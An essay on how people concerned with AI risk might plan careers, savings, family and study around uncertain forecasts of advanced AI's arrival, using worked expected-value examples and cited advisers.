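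Newer tests still show a gap in models' judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In August, Anthropic published a test of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which models had to predict which one experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time and human researchers about 77%, where random guessing would get 50%. The human score suggests that even good researchers often disagree about what is worth doing.

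Anthropic describes a faster change, with people now making only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder. Even if that is true, people may still do the most important work, since choosing a project is one decision and running it involves hundreds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. A skill may therefore stay useful in a real job for longer than its benchmark suggests.

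### Which skills do advisers expect to last?

Todd looks for four qualities in a skill: AI has trouble doing the last part of it, it becomes more useful as AI improves, people want much more of what it produces, and others can't learn it quickly. His example is electricians who work on data centres in Virginia, whose wages have risen because they are scarce and retraining takes time. The last quality counts in favour of long training, since research leads wouldn't be scarce if anyone could learn to lead research in three months.

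In its primer, 80,000 Hours lists skills that it expects to keep people employable through the next wave of automation, including policy and political skills, machine learning engineering for safety research, information security, organisation building, communications and forecasting. The list reflects its advisers' judgement, and the primer covers what AI could do only up to the end of 2024. Engineering now looks like the most doubtful skill on the list, because AI agents completed all the engineering in both projects that Kirgis and colleagues set.

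Todd says that each engineer now in effect manages about ten AI agents, and that many feel busier than before because they can't review code as fast as the agents produce it. He warns against leaving a field like this too soon, because the part AI can't do becomes more valuable until AI can do nearly everything.

The table applies this to the four kinds of skill the graduate might build. "Early" means automated AI research arrives before she would finish a PhD in 2032, and "late" means it arrives in the 2040s. The entries are judgements, and there is much less evidence for policy and management than for research.

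| Skill | Early automation | Late automation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Worth using now, but not worth years of study | Writing code loses value first; checking and designing systems lasts longer |
| Research judgement | Most of a PhD's benefit comes too late | Probably the best reason to do a PhD, especially learning to choose problems |
| Policy knowledge | Most useful to people whom officials already trust | Knowing the facts loses value; trust and authority keep theirs |
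| Management | Very useful to people who already have it | Still useful, though she would have to learn it mainly on the job |

Policy skills may outlast research skills because law and custom can keep a person in the job even once AI could do it. An AI system could draft a better memo than a junior official, but a minister may still want to hear from someone who is accountable for the advice. Officials also spend much of their careers earning trust, which AI can't do for them. A future official and a future researcher with the same timelines should therefore plan around different milestones. Automated AI research threatens the researcher's skills directly, whereas the official's might last until AI can do most desk jobs, or longer if governments insist on human decisions.

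Management is harder to plan for. Todd expects many organisations to need fewer junior staff and slightly more managers, each overseeing many AI agents. That would help experienced managers, but beginners would find fewer of the junior jobs in which managers usually start. The employers MATS interviewed also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution. If these forecasts are right, the graduate's job offer is worth more than the calculations showed, because a similar job might not exist in 2032.

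### Would training help her direct AI systems?

There is a good argument that AI makes training more valuable. If each person ends up directing hundreds of AI workers, as the 80,000 Hours primer predicts, someone who chooses projects well could pick good projects for all of them.

A PhD could be much easier to justify if AI later makes everyone more productive. Someone who spends six of her ten useful years on an unproductive PhD would have to become 2.5 times as effective to break even. But if AI makes everyone five times as productive in the last four years, she would have to become only 1.3 times as effective. Counting a year of work without AI as one unit, she would give up 6 units during the PhD and could produce 20 afterwards even without the training.

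That calculation assumes that AI multiplies the work of trained and untrained people equally, but sometimes AI replaces the training. London taxi drivers used to have to memorise the city's roads, and Todd points out that it's now much easier to start driving for Uber. By his figures, about three times as many people now work as drivers, and their pay has fallen by about 20%. He also suggests that a nurse with AI might one day do work that used to take a doctor with ten years' experience. A PhD would be a poor investment if AI could supply research judgement in the same way. The calculation also assumes that the extra work stays just as valuable when everyone else has hundreds of AI workers too, which seems unlikely.

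For now, AI still seems to need supervisors who can tell good research from bad. The models in Epoch AI's experiment overstated the quality of their methods, and a person who had never learned to check for random variation might have believed them. This is a reason to train in research judgement, at least until models can check their own work reliably. But none of these experiments compared trained and untrained people directing the same AI agents, so they don't show how much the training is worth.

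This evidence also doesn't compare a PhD with a job as a way to learn it. A PhD under a good supervisor probably teaches the judgement better, for the reasons Gleave gives. Money needn't stop a student from practising with agents if a whole TasteVal attempt costs under $300. A job at a leading AI company probably teaches the practical side better, since she would use the newest models all day alongside people who are good at using them. The primer suggests a generalist role at a startup that builds AI products. She could also learn the tools without either, by running small projects in her spare time, but she would have nobody to tell her when an agent's convincing result was wrong.

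Skill with a particular tool is also likely to go out of date quickly, because new models come out every few months. The graduate should care more about who would check her judgement than about which tools she would use. Before choosing, she could ask both the supervisor and the employer to tell her who decides what the AI agents work on and who reviews the results. If senior staff do both at the safety organisation and she would only pass their instructions to the agents, she would be learning the part of the job that AI is most likely to take over next.

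## What does a wrong guess cost in each direction?

The graduate could compare the job and the PhD carefully and still be wrong about when advanced AI will arrive. The table gives her four possible outcomes, where "early" means within about five years and "late" means after more than ten. It separates the effects on her own life from the effects on the world, because career advice in this field often covers only the effects on the world.

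| She plans for | AI arrives | Effect on her own life | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | She loses little by skipping the degree or the pension | She is working when it matters, though without much experience |
| Early | Late | She has fewer qualifications, less money and perhaps burnout | Some useful early work, but fewer skilled and senior people later |
| Late | Early | She has spent years on student pay for a degree she hardly uses | She is still a student, or very junior, in the decisive years |
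| Late | Late | She has an ordinary career and ordinary savings | She is skilled and well placed, but did less while the field was small |

Someone who wrongly plans for advanced AI to arrive early bears much of the harm herself. If she wrongly plans for it to arrive late, most of the harm is the safety work she didn't do, though she also loses a few years of better pay. If AI kills everyone, she dies under either plan. So an adviser who counts only the effect on the world will push people towards the early plan harder than their own interests justify. That may still be the right advice for someone who wants to make the sacrifice, as long as she knows she is making it.

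Nobody has followed people with different forecasts to see how their lives turned out. The evidence is a few press reports, some first-person accounts and one small survey.

### If AI comes later than planned

A few students have already left university because of AI. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told Forbes she worried she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that by August 2025 she was a technical writer at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and had no plans to go back. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work on deceptive AI behaviour at Redwood Research. In *No Fate But What We Make*, the blogger elmerdata calls this a "rare dropout wave" but names only these two students.

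Both found safety jobs, but a reporter is much more likely to hear about them than about someone who dropped out and found nothing. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a summer residency participant who was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional path.

Blair would have graduated in 2027 on a normal four-year schedule, so it is too early to say she was wrong about the date. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, every year in college is a year subtracted from that career.

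The extra working time gained by dropping out of college matters much less if the career turns out to be long. Suppose a student has two years of college left. If AI makes her work obsolete in four years, dropping out gives her four working years instead of two. If that takes 20 years, dropping out gives her 20 working years instead of 18, and she accomplishes less overall if the lack of a degree makes her more than 10% less effective.

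A loss of 10% seems quite likely. She couldn't become an administrator at the European Commission, for example, and many countries' skilled-work visas favour or require a degree. In *How do I plan my life*, a reader strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out, unless they have an excellent alternative. The reader suspected that degrees might become more valuable as signals. If AI helps every applicant do well on a work test, the test will be less useful for telling applicants apart.

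Established people can also miss out on their best later work. After *The Precipice* came out in 2020, Ord thought there wasn't enough time to write another book. In his Forethought essay, he says he was mistaken about how strong that argument was. He estimates that a book takes five years from planning to impact, so one he started in 2020 would have had its effect by about 2025. How much he lost depends on what he did instead, which might have been just as useful.

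#### Money and children

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. He thinks AI could wipe out humanity within ten years, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). Others in the field may not be saving for retirement either, since one forum discussion is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*.

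Suppose someone stops saving at 35 and realises at 45 that she'll need a pension at 65. With returns of 5% a year above inflation, she would have to save about twice as much each year as she would have needed to from 35. That is painful but possible on a good salary, and much harder on a small non-profit's pay.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes, as a rule of thumb, multiplying what you would normally save by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, that chance falls to 10% some time after 2050, so a person retiring then would save a tenth of the normal amount.

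This rule seems to cut her savings too far, because it would leave her with a tenth of a pension in the one case where she needs a full one. An extra dollar is worth more to her when she has less to spend. Suppose it is worth four times as much when her spending halves, and she works for 40 years and is retired for 20. Ignoring interest, she should then save about 40% of the normal amount, even though she gives herself only a 10% chance of needing it.

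The rule also treats savings as worthless once AI arrives, but they might be worth far more. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* tells readers in their thirties or younger that a dollar will usually do them more good today than after 2050, because the future will probably be either very rich or very bad. A commenter replied that if AI makes the economy grow explosively, ordinary investments might grow with it. Neither writer can be confident about how property will work after such a change. The essay still recommends an emergency fund, which would help someone who wants to change career at short notice.

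Many people in the field don't act on their forecasts in their personal lives. The blogger jefftk, in *Personal AI Planning*, expects that serious changes could come within two to five years and takes this seriously at work, but still saves for retirement and raises children for "the world of the recent past". This apparent inconsistency does little harm if AI arrives early, since a family that saved as usual has only missed some holidays.

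Delaying children could be a much more serious mistake. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says that some people working on these risks are deciding whether to delay having children or not have them at all, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. *Eleven practical ways* advises people not to rush, arguing that by the 2030s medicine will make having children in one's forties about as routine as it is in one's thirties today. That advice also depends on fast AI progress. If a woman delays for ten years because she expects AI soon, and AI comes late, the medicine will probably be late too. She may then be unable to have a child, even though she could still rebuild her savings.

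#### Exhaustion

Someone who thinks she has three years to prevent a catastrophe may work at a pace she couldn't sustain for longer. In an interview with Rodriguez (2026), Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org, described his team's survey of people working on AI, animal welfare and other large problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Among respondents, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Just over half said psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, though very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

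These figures are high, but people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. The results Greenberg described also don't compare people with short and long timelines, so they can't show that expecting AI soon makes burnout more likely. A reader of *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (Hazell, 2026) compared the survey with a large *Nature* survey, in which 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Doctoral students also report poor mental health, so choosing the PhD wouldn't protect the graduate.

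Insecure jobs could explain some of the strain. Another of Hazell's readers pointed to the series of short fellowships, extensions and grants that many newcomers live on, like a postdoc's life but with contracts of months instead of years. Three of the 18 MATS fellows in one group were unemployed five months after their extension ended. But a programme manager quoted in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* thinks burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because they find it hard to justify stepping away from work that might prevent extinction.

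Overwork is a reasonable gamble only if AI comes early. Someone who works 50% more than usual for three years gains 18 months of extra work. If AI transforms the world at the end of the third year, she keeps all of it. If AI is late and she needs 18 months off to recover, she has gained nothing. Greenberg would call even this too generous, since he thinks people who never rest get less done in the first place, like a runner who tries to win a race by going at maximum speed the whole way.

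#### Credibility

Ord worries that people who name a year for the arrival of advanced AI will lose credibility when that year passes. An academic may mean a 50% chance of arrival by then, but Ord says most people will feel entitled to complain after that date if nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, though it was meant as an illustration.

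The November forecasts make this less certain, because Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely during 2027. If they are wrong, the whole field could lose credibility, including people who never gave a date. Ord thinks that by 2035 officials could regard the idea of AI risk as discredited, just when they most need to hear about it.

A wrong guess can also affect family relationships. According to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a parent can believe that the risk is real and still think their child is crazy for dropping out. If advanced AI then arrives years later than the child expected, discussing that decision with the parent won't get easier.

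### If AI comes sooner than planned

If AI transformed the world in the summer of 2029, the graduate would probably be in the second year of her PhD. She might have published something useful, but she wouldn't have a job at an AI company, a position in government or much of a reputation. She could leave and look for work, and 80,000 Hours expects good opportunities to continue for some years after AGI. But employers would have little time to train her, and people making decisions would mostly listen to colleagues they knew.

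She would also have missed the years when few others were doing the work. Technical AI safety doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, and if it kept doubling every three years, it would be about ten times its 2025 size by 2035.

Todd partly missed such a period himself. In 2015 and 2016, OpenAI had just been founded, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was recent, and AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. 80,000 Hours put out what Todd calls a "mini call to action", telling people it was a good time to start working on AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he almost wishes he had followed this advice more, because people who did are now often very senior in non-profits, safety teams and governments.

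He had good reasons not to. He thought building the effective altruism community suited his skills better, and that its members could move to whichever problem turned out to be most pressing. Some probably did move into AI safety because of his work, which may be why he only "almost" regrets his choice. His evidence is also about the people who stayed and did well, and he doesn't say how many others joined in 2016 and left.

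Todd's and Ord's cases both support starting early on work that takes a long time. Todd wishes he had moved sooner instead of waiting, and Ord, who hurried, wishes he had left room for something slow. The people who moved in 2016 did well even though AI didn't transform the world within ten years, because they joined a tiny field and had a decade to rise within it. Neither case is a good reason to drop everything for a project that only matters if transformative AI arrives within three years.

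### Which mistake is easier to repair?

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives the main argument for erring on the side of short timelines. He says it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse, because if AI comes late there is still time to make a new plan, while work for early arrival has to happen now or not at all.

Someone who wrongly plans for early arrival also has time to correct her mistake, because she finds out as the years pass without advanced AI. A person who wrongly plans for late arrival may get some warning from new forecasts, but in the worst case she finds out only when AI arrives. Other people can also make up for part of the mistake of expecting AI too early. MacAskill and Taylor, writing for Forethought, point out that if automated AI research came in 2045, the safety community would have had 20 more years to build up resources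 and understand the problem.

Delaney accepts the reply that some long-term work can't wait, because its steps have to happen in sequence. One of Ord's examples is founding a research field. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments want to hire, and nobody could have produced that many in a year by spending more money.

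The harm from a delay depends on the kind of work. Take a project that needs ten years and produces all its benefit at the end, such as a difficult international agreement. Starting it in January 2030 instead of January 2027 ruins it only if advanced AI arrives between January 2037 and January 2040. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, the chance of that is about 3%, so the delay lowers the project's chance of finishing in time from 24% to about 21%, and its expected value by an eighth. On the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast, the expected value falls by about a sixteenth. But if someone spends the same three years putting off work that is only useful if AI arrives early, there is around a 40% chance on Kokotajlo's curve that AI arrives before she starts.

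Work that compounds is different because, until growth levels off, a movement that grows by 25% a year will be only about half as big if it starts three years late. A career is somewhere between the two. An official who starts three years late loses three years in senior positions, when she would have had the most influence.

So Delaney's argument is strong for most single projects but weak for founding things that grow. It also covers only the effect on the world. A person's health, marriage or plans for children may be much harder to repair than a research agenda, which changes the answer for some people.

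For the graduate, who is 22, the early mistake is clearly easier to repair. If she takes the job and AI still looks distant in 2032, she can start a PhD at 28 and finish at about 33. She would have to win another place, but she would apply with five years of research experience. If she starts the PhD now and AI arrives in 2029, she can't go back and take the job. The reply applies to her mainly if her real alternative is to found something. Because she already has her first degree, she also risks less than a student who drops out without one.

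A senior official is in almost the opposite position, because she would find it very hard to switch from the early plan to the late one. She spent perhaps 15 years earning her post, and if she resigns to join a think tank because she expects advanced AI by 2028, she may never get an equally influential one back. But she rarely has to resign to prepare for early arrival. She can work on AI in her current post, and if advanced AI comes late, she will still have her rank and pension. Her main risk is to her reputation, so she should tell ministers that advanced AI might arrive by 2028 without promising that it will.

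The decision is hardest for a 35-year-old with children. She may have the experience that employers can't find, so the world could lose a lot if she waits and advanced AI arrives early. But *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that people like her may also have a spouse, a professional network, close friends and a city they like, and that they still need a suitable role after the transition. It argues that a field that encourages people to make such changes has some responsibility for what happens to them.

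If she takes a 30% pay cut for three years and AI comes late, she has lost nearly a year's salary, which is probably the easiest loss to recover. A correct forecast in 2030 won't help much if her partner left a good job so the family could move to San Francisco, or if she can't get back into her old profession after three years away. She therefore has reason to require more than the graduate before she switches, such as a firm job offer that lets the family stay where they are, even if she and the graduate agree exactly about when AI will arrive.

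## How do people hedge, and when does it help?

When either kind of wrong guess could do a lot of damage, people can hedge by choosing a plan that does reasonably well whenever AI arrives, much as investors own both shares and bonds. But a simple mixture of plans doesn't help someone who only wants to maximise her expected impact. Suppose one plan is worth 10 units in expectation and another is worth 8. If she spends half her time on each and gets half the benefit of each, her expected impact is 9 units. She would do better to put all her time into the first plan, even though it might fail completely.

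Investors who hedge accept a lower average return because losing all their savings would hurt them far more than doubling their savings would help. That reason doesn't apply to one researcher's impact on the world, since many other people are working on the same problem.

A mixture can still be the better choice if it keeps most of both benefits. Suppose one plan produces 10 units of benefit if AI comes early and none if it comes late, and another does the reverse. If the two dates are equally likely, each plan produces 5 on average. A mixture that keeps 70% of both benefits produces 7 in either case, so it is better than both plans. With these payoffs, the mixture is better whenever the share it keeps is larger than the probability of the more likely date. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will come early therefore needs a mixture that keeps more than 80% of both benefits, which is hard to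 find. Doing safety research within a PhD is probably the best example of a mixture, because the student learns to lead research while producing some that could help soon, though with fewer supervisors to choose from.

Keeping a choice open also helps if she will learn more before she has to make it. She can usually count on learning about herself. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* recommends an internship or fellowship before committing to a doctorate, and after a few months of research she would know much better whether she likes it. She can count less on learning when advanced AI will arrive. Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks this uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only blunt responses will be left. That may be too pessimistic for career decisions, since a partial update like November's can be enough to change a close one.

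Finally, she may care about her own life as well as her impact. She could reasonably give up some expected impact to avoid being 40 with no savings and no job. But this justifies only hedges that protect her, such as an emergency fund or a skill that employers pay for, and not dividing her research between two agendas.

### Applying before deciding

The easiest hedge is to apply for positions one might not take. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), the safety researcher Bilal Chughtai argues that junior researchers without firm plans should apply for PhDs even if they aren't sure they want one, because universities work on a slow calendar. Many deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following autumn, so applicants have most of a year to change their minds. Someone who applies this month could start in autumn 2027, while someone who doesn't will probably have to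 wait until autumn 2028.

Chughtai guesses that applying takes at least a few days of full-time work, and up to a few weeks for careful applications to many programmes. Fees are generally about $80 each. An applicant who spends two weeks applying might have a one-in-ten chance of both getting an offer and wanting to take it. Applying would then be worthwhile if the PhD were better than her alternative by about five months' worth of work, which is a small difference for a decision that affects several years.

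One of his readers found the argument convincing but thought two weeks was too little time, partly because a chatbot had estimated that a single application would take 43 to 59 hours. Others replied that this estimate was far too high, and one had applied to machine learning programmes in two weeks and got an offer. The slowest part is finding people to write references. The first reader decided to apply, and two of the three people they asked for a reference soon agreed.

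Readers disagreed about how many applications to send. One recommended sending a lot, because the first takes most of the work. Another, who applied in chemistry, did well by tailoring each application and knew better-qualified people who spent less time on each and got more rejections. Someone who is hedging should probably send fewer, since an offer from a programme she would never attend gives her no extra choice.

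Chughtai had applied for PhDs the year before, while unsure whether to do one, and received several good offers. He became keener on a PhD over the following year, but five weeks after publishing the essay, he wrote in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025) that he was about to join a leading AI company's safety team. He is at Google DeepMind, according to the FAR.AI profile *Bilal Chughtai*. His case shows that applying doesn't commit anyone to a PhD, but it is weaker evidence that the offers helped him, since he seems to have found something he preferred.

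The graduate could similarly take the job, accept the PhD place and make the final choice next summer, because the job would start months before the PhD. By then she would have about eight months' experience of safety work and know whether the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 still looked plausible.

Other people would bear much of the burden. A small organisation might spend months training her only to lose her, or a supervisor might keep a place for a student who never came. Chughtai recommends being open with the supervisor about this possibility, and she should be just as open with the employer. The employer might then withdraw its offer. If it doesn't, this plan is probably better than choosing between the two offers now.

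### What is a planned exit worth?

A student can also start a degree while planning to leave early if AI seems close. *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, in which the first-year student compares sprinting with investing, doesn't include this option. Under short timelines, sprinting produced 5 units and investing produced 0. Under medium timelines, sprinting produced 2 and investing produced 50. Sprinting was therefore better only if the student was more than about 91% confident in short timelines.

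Suppose that leaving early rescues 3 units if timelines prove short. If p is the chance of short timelines, the two plans are now equal when

5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 48/50, or 96%. A student who was 93% sure of short timelines should have sprinted before, but should now invest and be ready to leave.

This assumes that the warning is completely reliable and comes early enough to act on. If it comes early enough in only half of cases, the exit saves 1.5 units on average, and the threshold falls to 93%. The student might also leave because of a false alarm. In the last row of the table, this has a one-in-five chance of happening under medium timelines, and a student who leaves by mistake gets only what the sprinter would have got.

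The table also repeats the calculation with more modest payoffs, where sprinting produces 5 whenever AI arrives and investing produces 0 or 10.

| Exit plan | Sprint wins above (5 and 2 against 0 and 50) | Sprint wins above (5 and 5 against 0 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 50% |
| Warning always comes in time | 96% | 71% |
| Warning comes in time half the time | 93% | 59% |
| The same, with false alarms | 92% | 53% |

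The exit matters much more with the modest payoffs. If the chance of short timelines is 35–65%, as Lifland and colleagues estimated in November, a perfectly reliable exit makes investing the better plan across the whole range. With the unreliable warning and false alarms, the threshold falls within the range again, so the better plan depends on where in the range the chance lies.

False alarms matter most when the degree is very valuable. With the original payoffs and even odds, a perfectly reliable exit adds 1.5 units to the expected value of investing, and each percentage point of false-alarm risk subtracts about a quarter of a unit. A false-alarm risk above about 6% would make the exit plan worse than staying. A student whose degree was worth 50 units should leave only on very strong evidence.

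The estimate of 3 units may also be too high. The student has to find work after leaving, and even a fellowship can mean months of waiting. If the warning comes a year before AI transforms the world, the student could spend much of that year applying for jobs and learning to do the first one.

### Choosing when to leave

A vague intention to leave if things change is a weak exit plan, because students can always find a reason to finish one more paper. Setting a date in advance to decide whether to leave makes the decision harder to avoid. Doing this once a year is probably often enough, and it would keep students from reconsidering their whole careers whenever a company releases a new model. Ord similarly thinks that taking long timelines seriously means spending less time on the daily news about AI.

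She also needs to decide what would make her leave. She could decide to leave if the median date of a forecast she trusts falls before her graduation. But if she trusts the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, its median already falls before then, so under that rule she wouldn't start the program.

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggested a rule that doesn't depend on forecasts. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people wrongly assume they have to finish a PhD. In his view, a student who is offered a research job at a serious organisation, and expects it to go better than the PhD, already has what she wanted from the PhD and should take the job. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team, though he admitted he was very biased about whether this was the right decision.

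This rule is more dependable than waiting for a warning, because a job offer is easy to recognise and she knows she has somewhere to go. But most students don't get such offers, and Engels had already done what Nanda called "really fantastic work". A student with no offer would still need to review the forecasts on her chosen date each year, and perhaps start applying for jobs well before she was ready to leave.

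Leaving can also harm people who stay. Chughtai warns that it may upset a supervisor and harm the safety community, presumably because a professor who loses one safety student may be slower to accept the next. Chughtai also notes that AI companies often release employees' shares gradually, which can keep people in jobs longer than they would like. An employee who plans to leave for a PhD or a government post would therefore do well to decide in advance how much money is enough.

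### Taking leave, or training for less time

A leave of absence can let students leave a degree early and still return to it. According to *Trevor Levin* (Coefficient Giving), Levin was a student in Harvard's joint programme in law and public policy, and joined the funder's AI policy team in June 2023. Four years of leave have let him do that work while keeping the option to return to his master's.

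Most students can't count on four years of leave. Stanford University's *5.3.1 Leaves of Absence*, last updated in 2019, normally allows graduate students up to a year at a time, and the department can refuse. Students on leave get no pay from teaching or research posts or from most fellowships, and they generally can't live in university housing. The time limit on their degree keeps running. A foreign student who spends five months or more outside the United States loses her visa status. The current rules, in Stanford University's *Voluntary Leaves of Absence for Graduate Students*, still limit leave to two years in total.

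Other universities differ on the details. Lehigh University's *2026-27 Catalog* also allows up to two years of leave before a student must reapply, but there the time away doesn't count toward the deadline for finishing the degree. Nanda thinks a year's leave is often quite easy to get.

A two-year leave may be too short to protect a student who is wrong about when advanced AI will arrive. If she goes on leave in January 2027 because she expects AI to transform the world by 2030, she will have to return or give up her place in January 2029, before she knows whether she was right. Leave is more useful for finding out whether she likes a job and is good at it, which she'll probably know within a year.

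She could instead choose a shorter degree, which has a much lower break-even boost. A master's also gives her a natural point to reconsider, when she can take a job or apply for a PhD. But master's students usually pay tuition, whereas PhD students usually get funding. Two years is also too short to learn much about choosing research projects. A three- or four-year European PhD is a better compromise for a future research lead who already has a master's.

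Some people also keep up a skill they could sell elsewhere, such as software engineering. This mainly protects them if safety funding dries up or their own project fails. It takes almost no extra time if they use the skill in their main work. Otherwise, even half a day of practice a week takes up a tenth of their working time, which is a lot for a precaution. Savings offer similar protection without taking any working time. In his essay on AI companies, Chughtai counts high pay as career capital because it lets people take riskier paths later.

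### Mediocre at both

The main argument against hedging is that someone who divides her effort may never become good enough at anything to matter. A mixture beats a single plan only if half the effort brings well over half the benefit, and in competitive fields it often brings less than half. If an employer hires the best of 200 applicants, someone who spent half her time preparing for a different career has less than half the chance she would have had with full-time preparation, and perhaps almost none.

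The first-year student suggests that you can "diversify your skill profile" and needn't commit entirely to one timeline. The student speaks Chinese, which could be useful in AI governance, and thinks policy analysis, machine learning engineering, institutional design and a good deal of mathematics are all learnable. Each may be learnable on its own, but a student who spends a year on each will be a beginner in four fields, competing with people who have spent four years in one.

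Being very good at one thing can be a hedge. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky imagines someone who excels at a skill that will never get them a job working directly on the most important problems. They will still know other excellent people they would never have met otherwise, and can influence them to do a lot of good. Karnofsky was talking about careers in general. Contacts like these take years to build, so this hedge helps much more if advanced AI comes late.

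*Policy career planning* recommends preparing broadly, staying near the places where opportunities to influence decisions open up, and being free to move fast when they do. But the essay also recommends becoming a leading expert on one narrow question. A newcomer can do both if her broad preparation is mostly reading and meeting people, and she spends most of her working week on the narrow question. This won't work if she tries to become an expert on export controls, liability law and model testing at the same time.

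This objection is much stronger against hedges that take up a lot of working time. Splitting every week between two careers greatly affects how good someone becomes at her main job, while applications, an exit date and an emergency fund barely affect it. If the graduate takes the job, she should concentrate on it until next summer and not spend her evenings getting a head start on the PhD.

### Dividing the work among people

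A community can hedge without this loss, because different people can focus on different arrival dates for advanced AI. Suppose an employee of a leading AI company can produce 10 units of work that helps if AI comes early, or 6 that helps if it comes late. A school-leaver can produce 1 unit for early arrival or 6 for late. If both split their time equally, they produce a total of 5.5 units for early arrival and 6 for late. If the employee works only on early arrival and the school-leaver only on late, they produce 10 and 6.

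They should divide the work this way even if they agree about when AI will arrive, which is why Delaney wants company staff and high-school students to plan for different dates. The staff already have access to the systems and the people who build them, and the students have time to train. So a person's plan is weak evidence of her forecast, and a newcomer shouldn't assume that she has to plan for early arrival just because the experienced people she admires are doing so.

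Delaney also sorts kinds of work by how soon advanced AI might arrive. Policy and governance work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines. Building career capital, growing the community, and policy work in China and middle powers suit medium and long timelines. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, which would make it a good choice for someone unsure which to expect. One of Delaney's readers suggested making a grid of specific projects and arrival dates, with a rough estimate of each project's leverage for each date, to find projects that do well across all of them. The estimates would be guesses, but the grid would also show which dates nobody was preparing for.

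Ord thinks the world as a whole should hedge more against advanced AI arriving early, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival than its probability alone would suggest. But he thinks the people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly, and worries that they may have gone past hedging and started betting on early arrival. A hedge would leave plenty of people working on new research fields, books and institutions that become useful in the 2030s. If the whole field bet on early arrival and AI came late, those things wouldn't exist when people needed them.

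Ord isn't sure this is happening, since it's hard to know everything the field is working on. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones. That is weak evidence, because people with urgent projects have more reason to make public appeals than people five years into a government career.

Levin isn't sure that the field's allocation differs much from what his numbers imply. With early work counted three times, about 44% of the weight falls before 2029, 43% between 2029 and 2036, and 13% later. Even with weights that strongly favour early arrival, more than half of the field's effort should go to work that pays off in 2029 or later.

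Ord and Levin could disagree about whether the same field was hedging or betting. Greenblatt gives the years before 2029 15% of the importance before any adjustment for leverage, which is how much more an hour of work achieves in those years. Levin gets 44% after the adjustment. If a third of the field's effort were aimed at those years, that would be more than twice Greenblatt's figure but less than Levin's. Delaney has suggested analysing how much of the community's effort goes to each timeline. That would show whether a third is close to the actual share, but people would still have to agree on the leverage.
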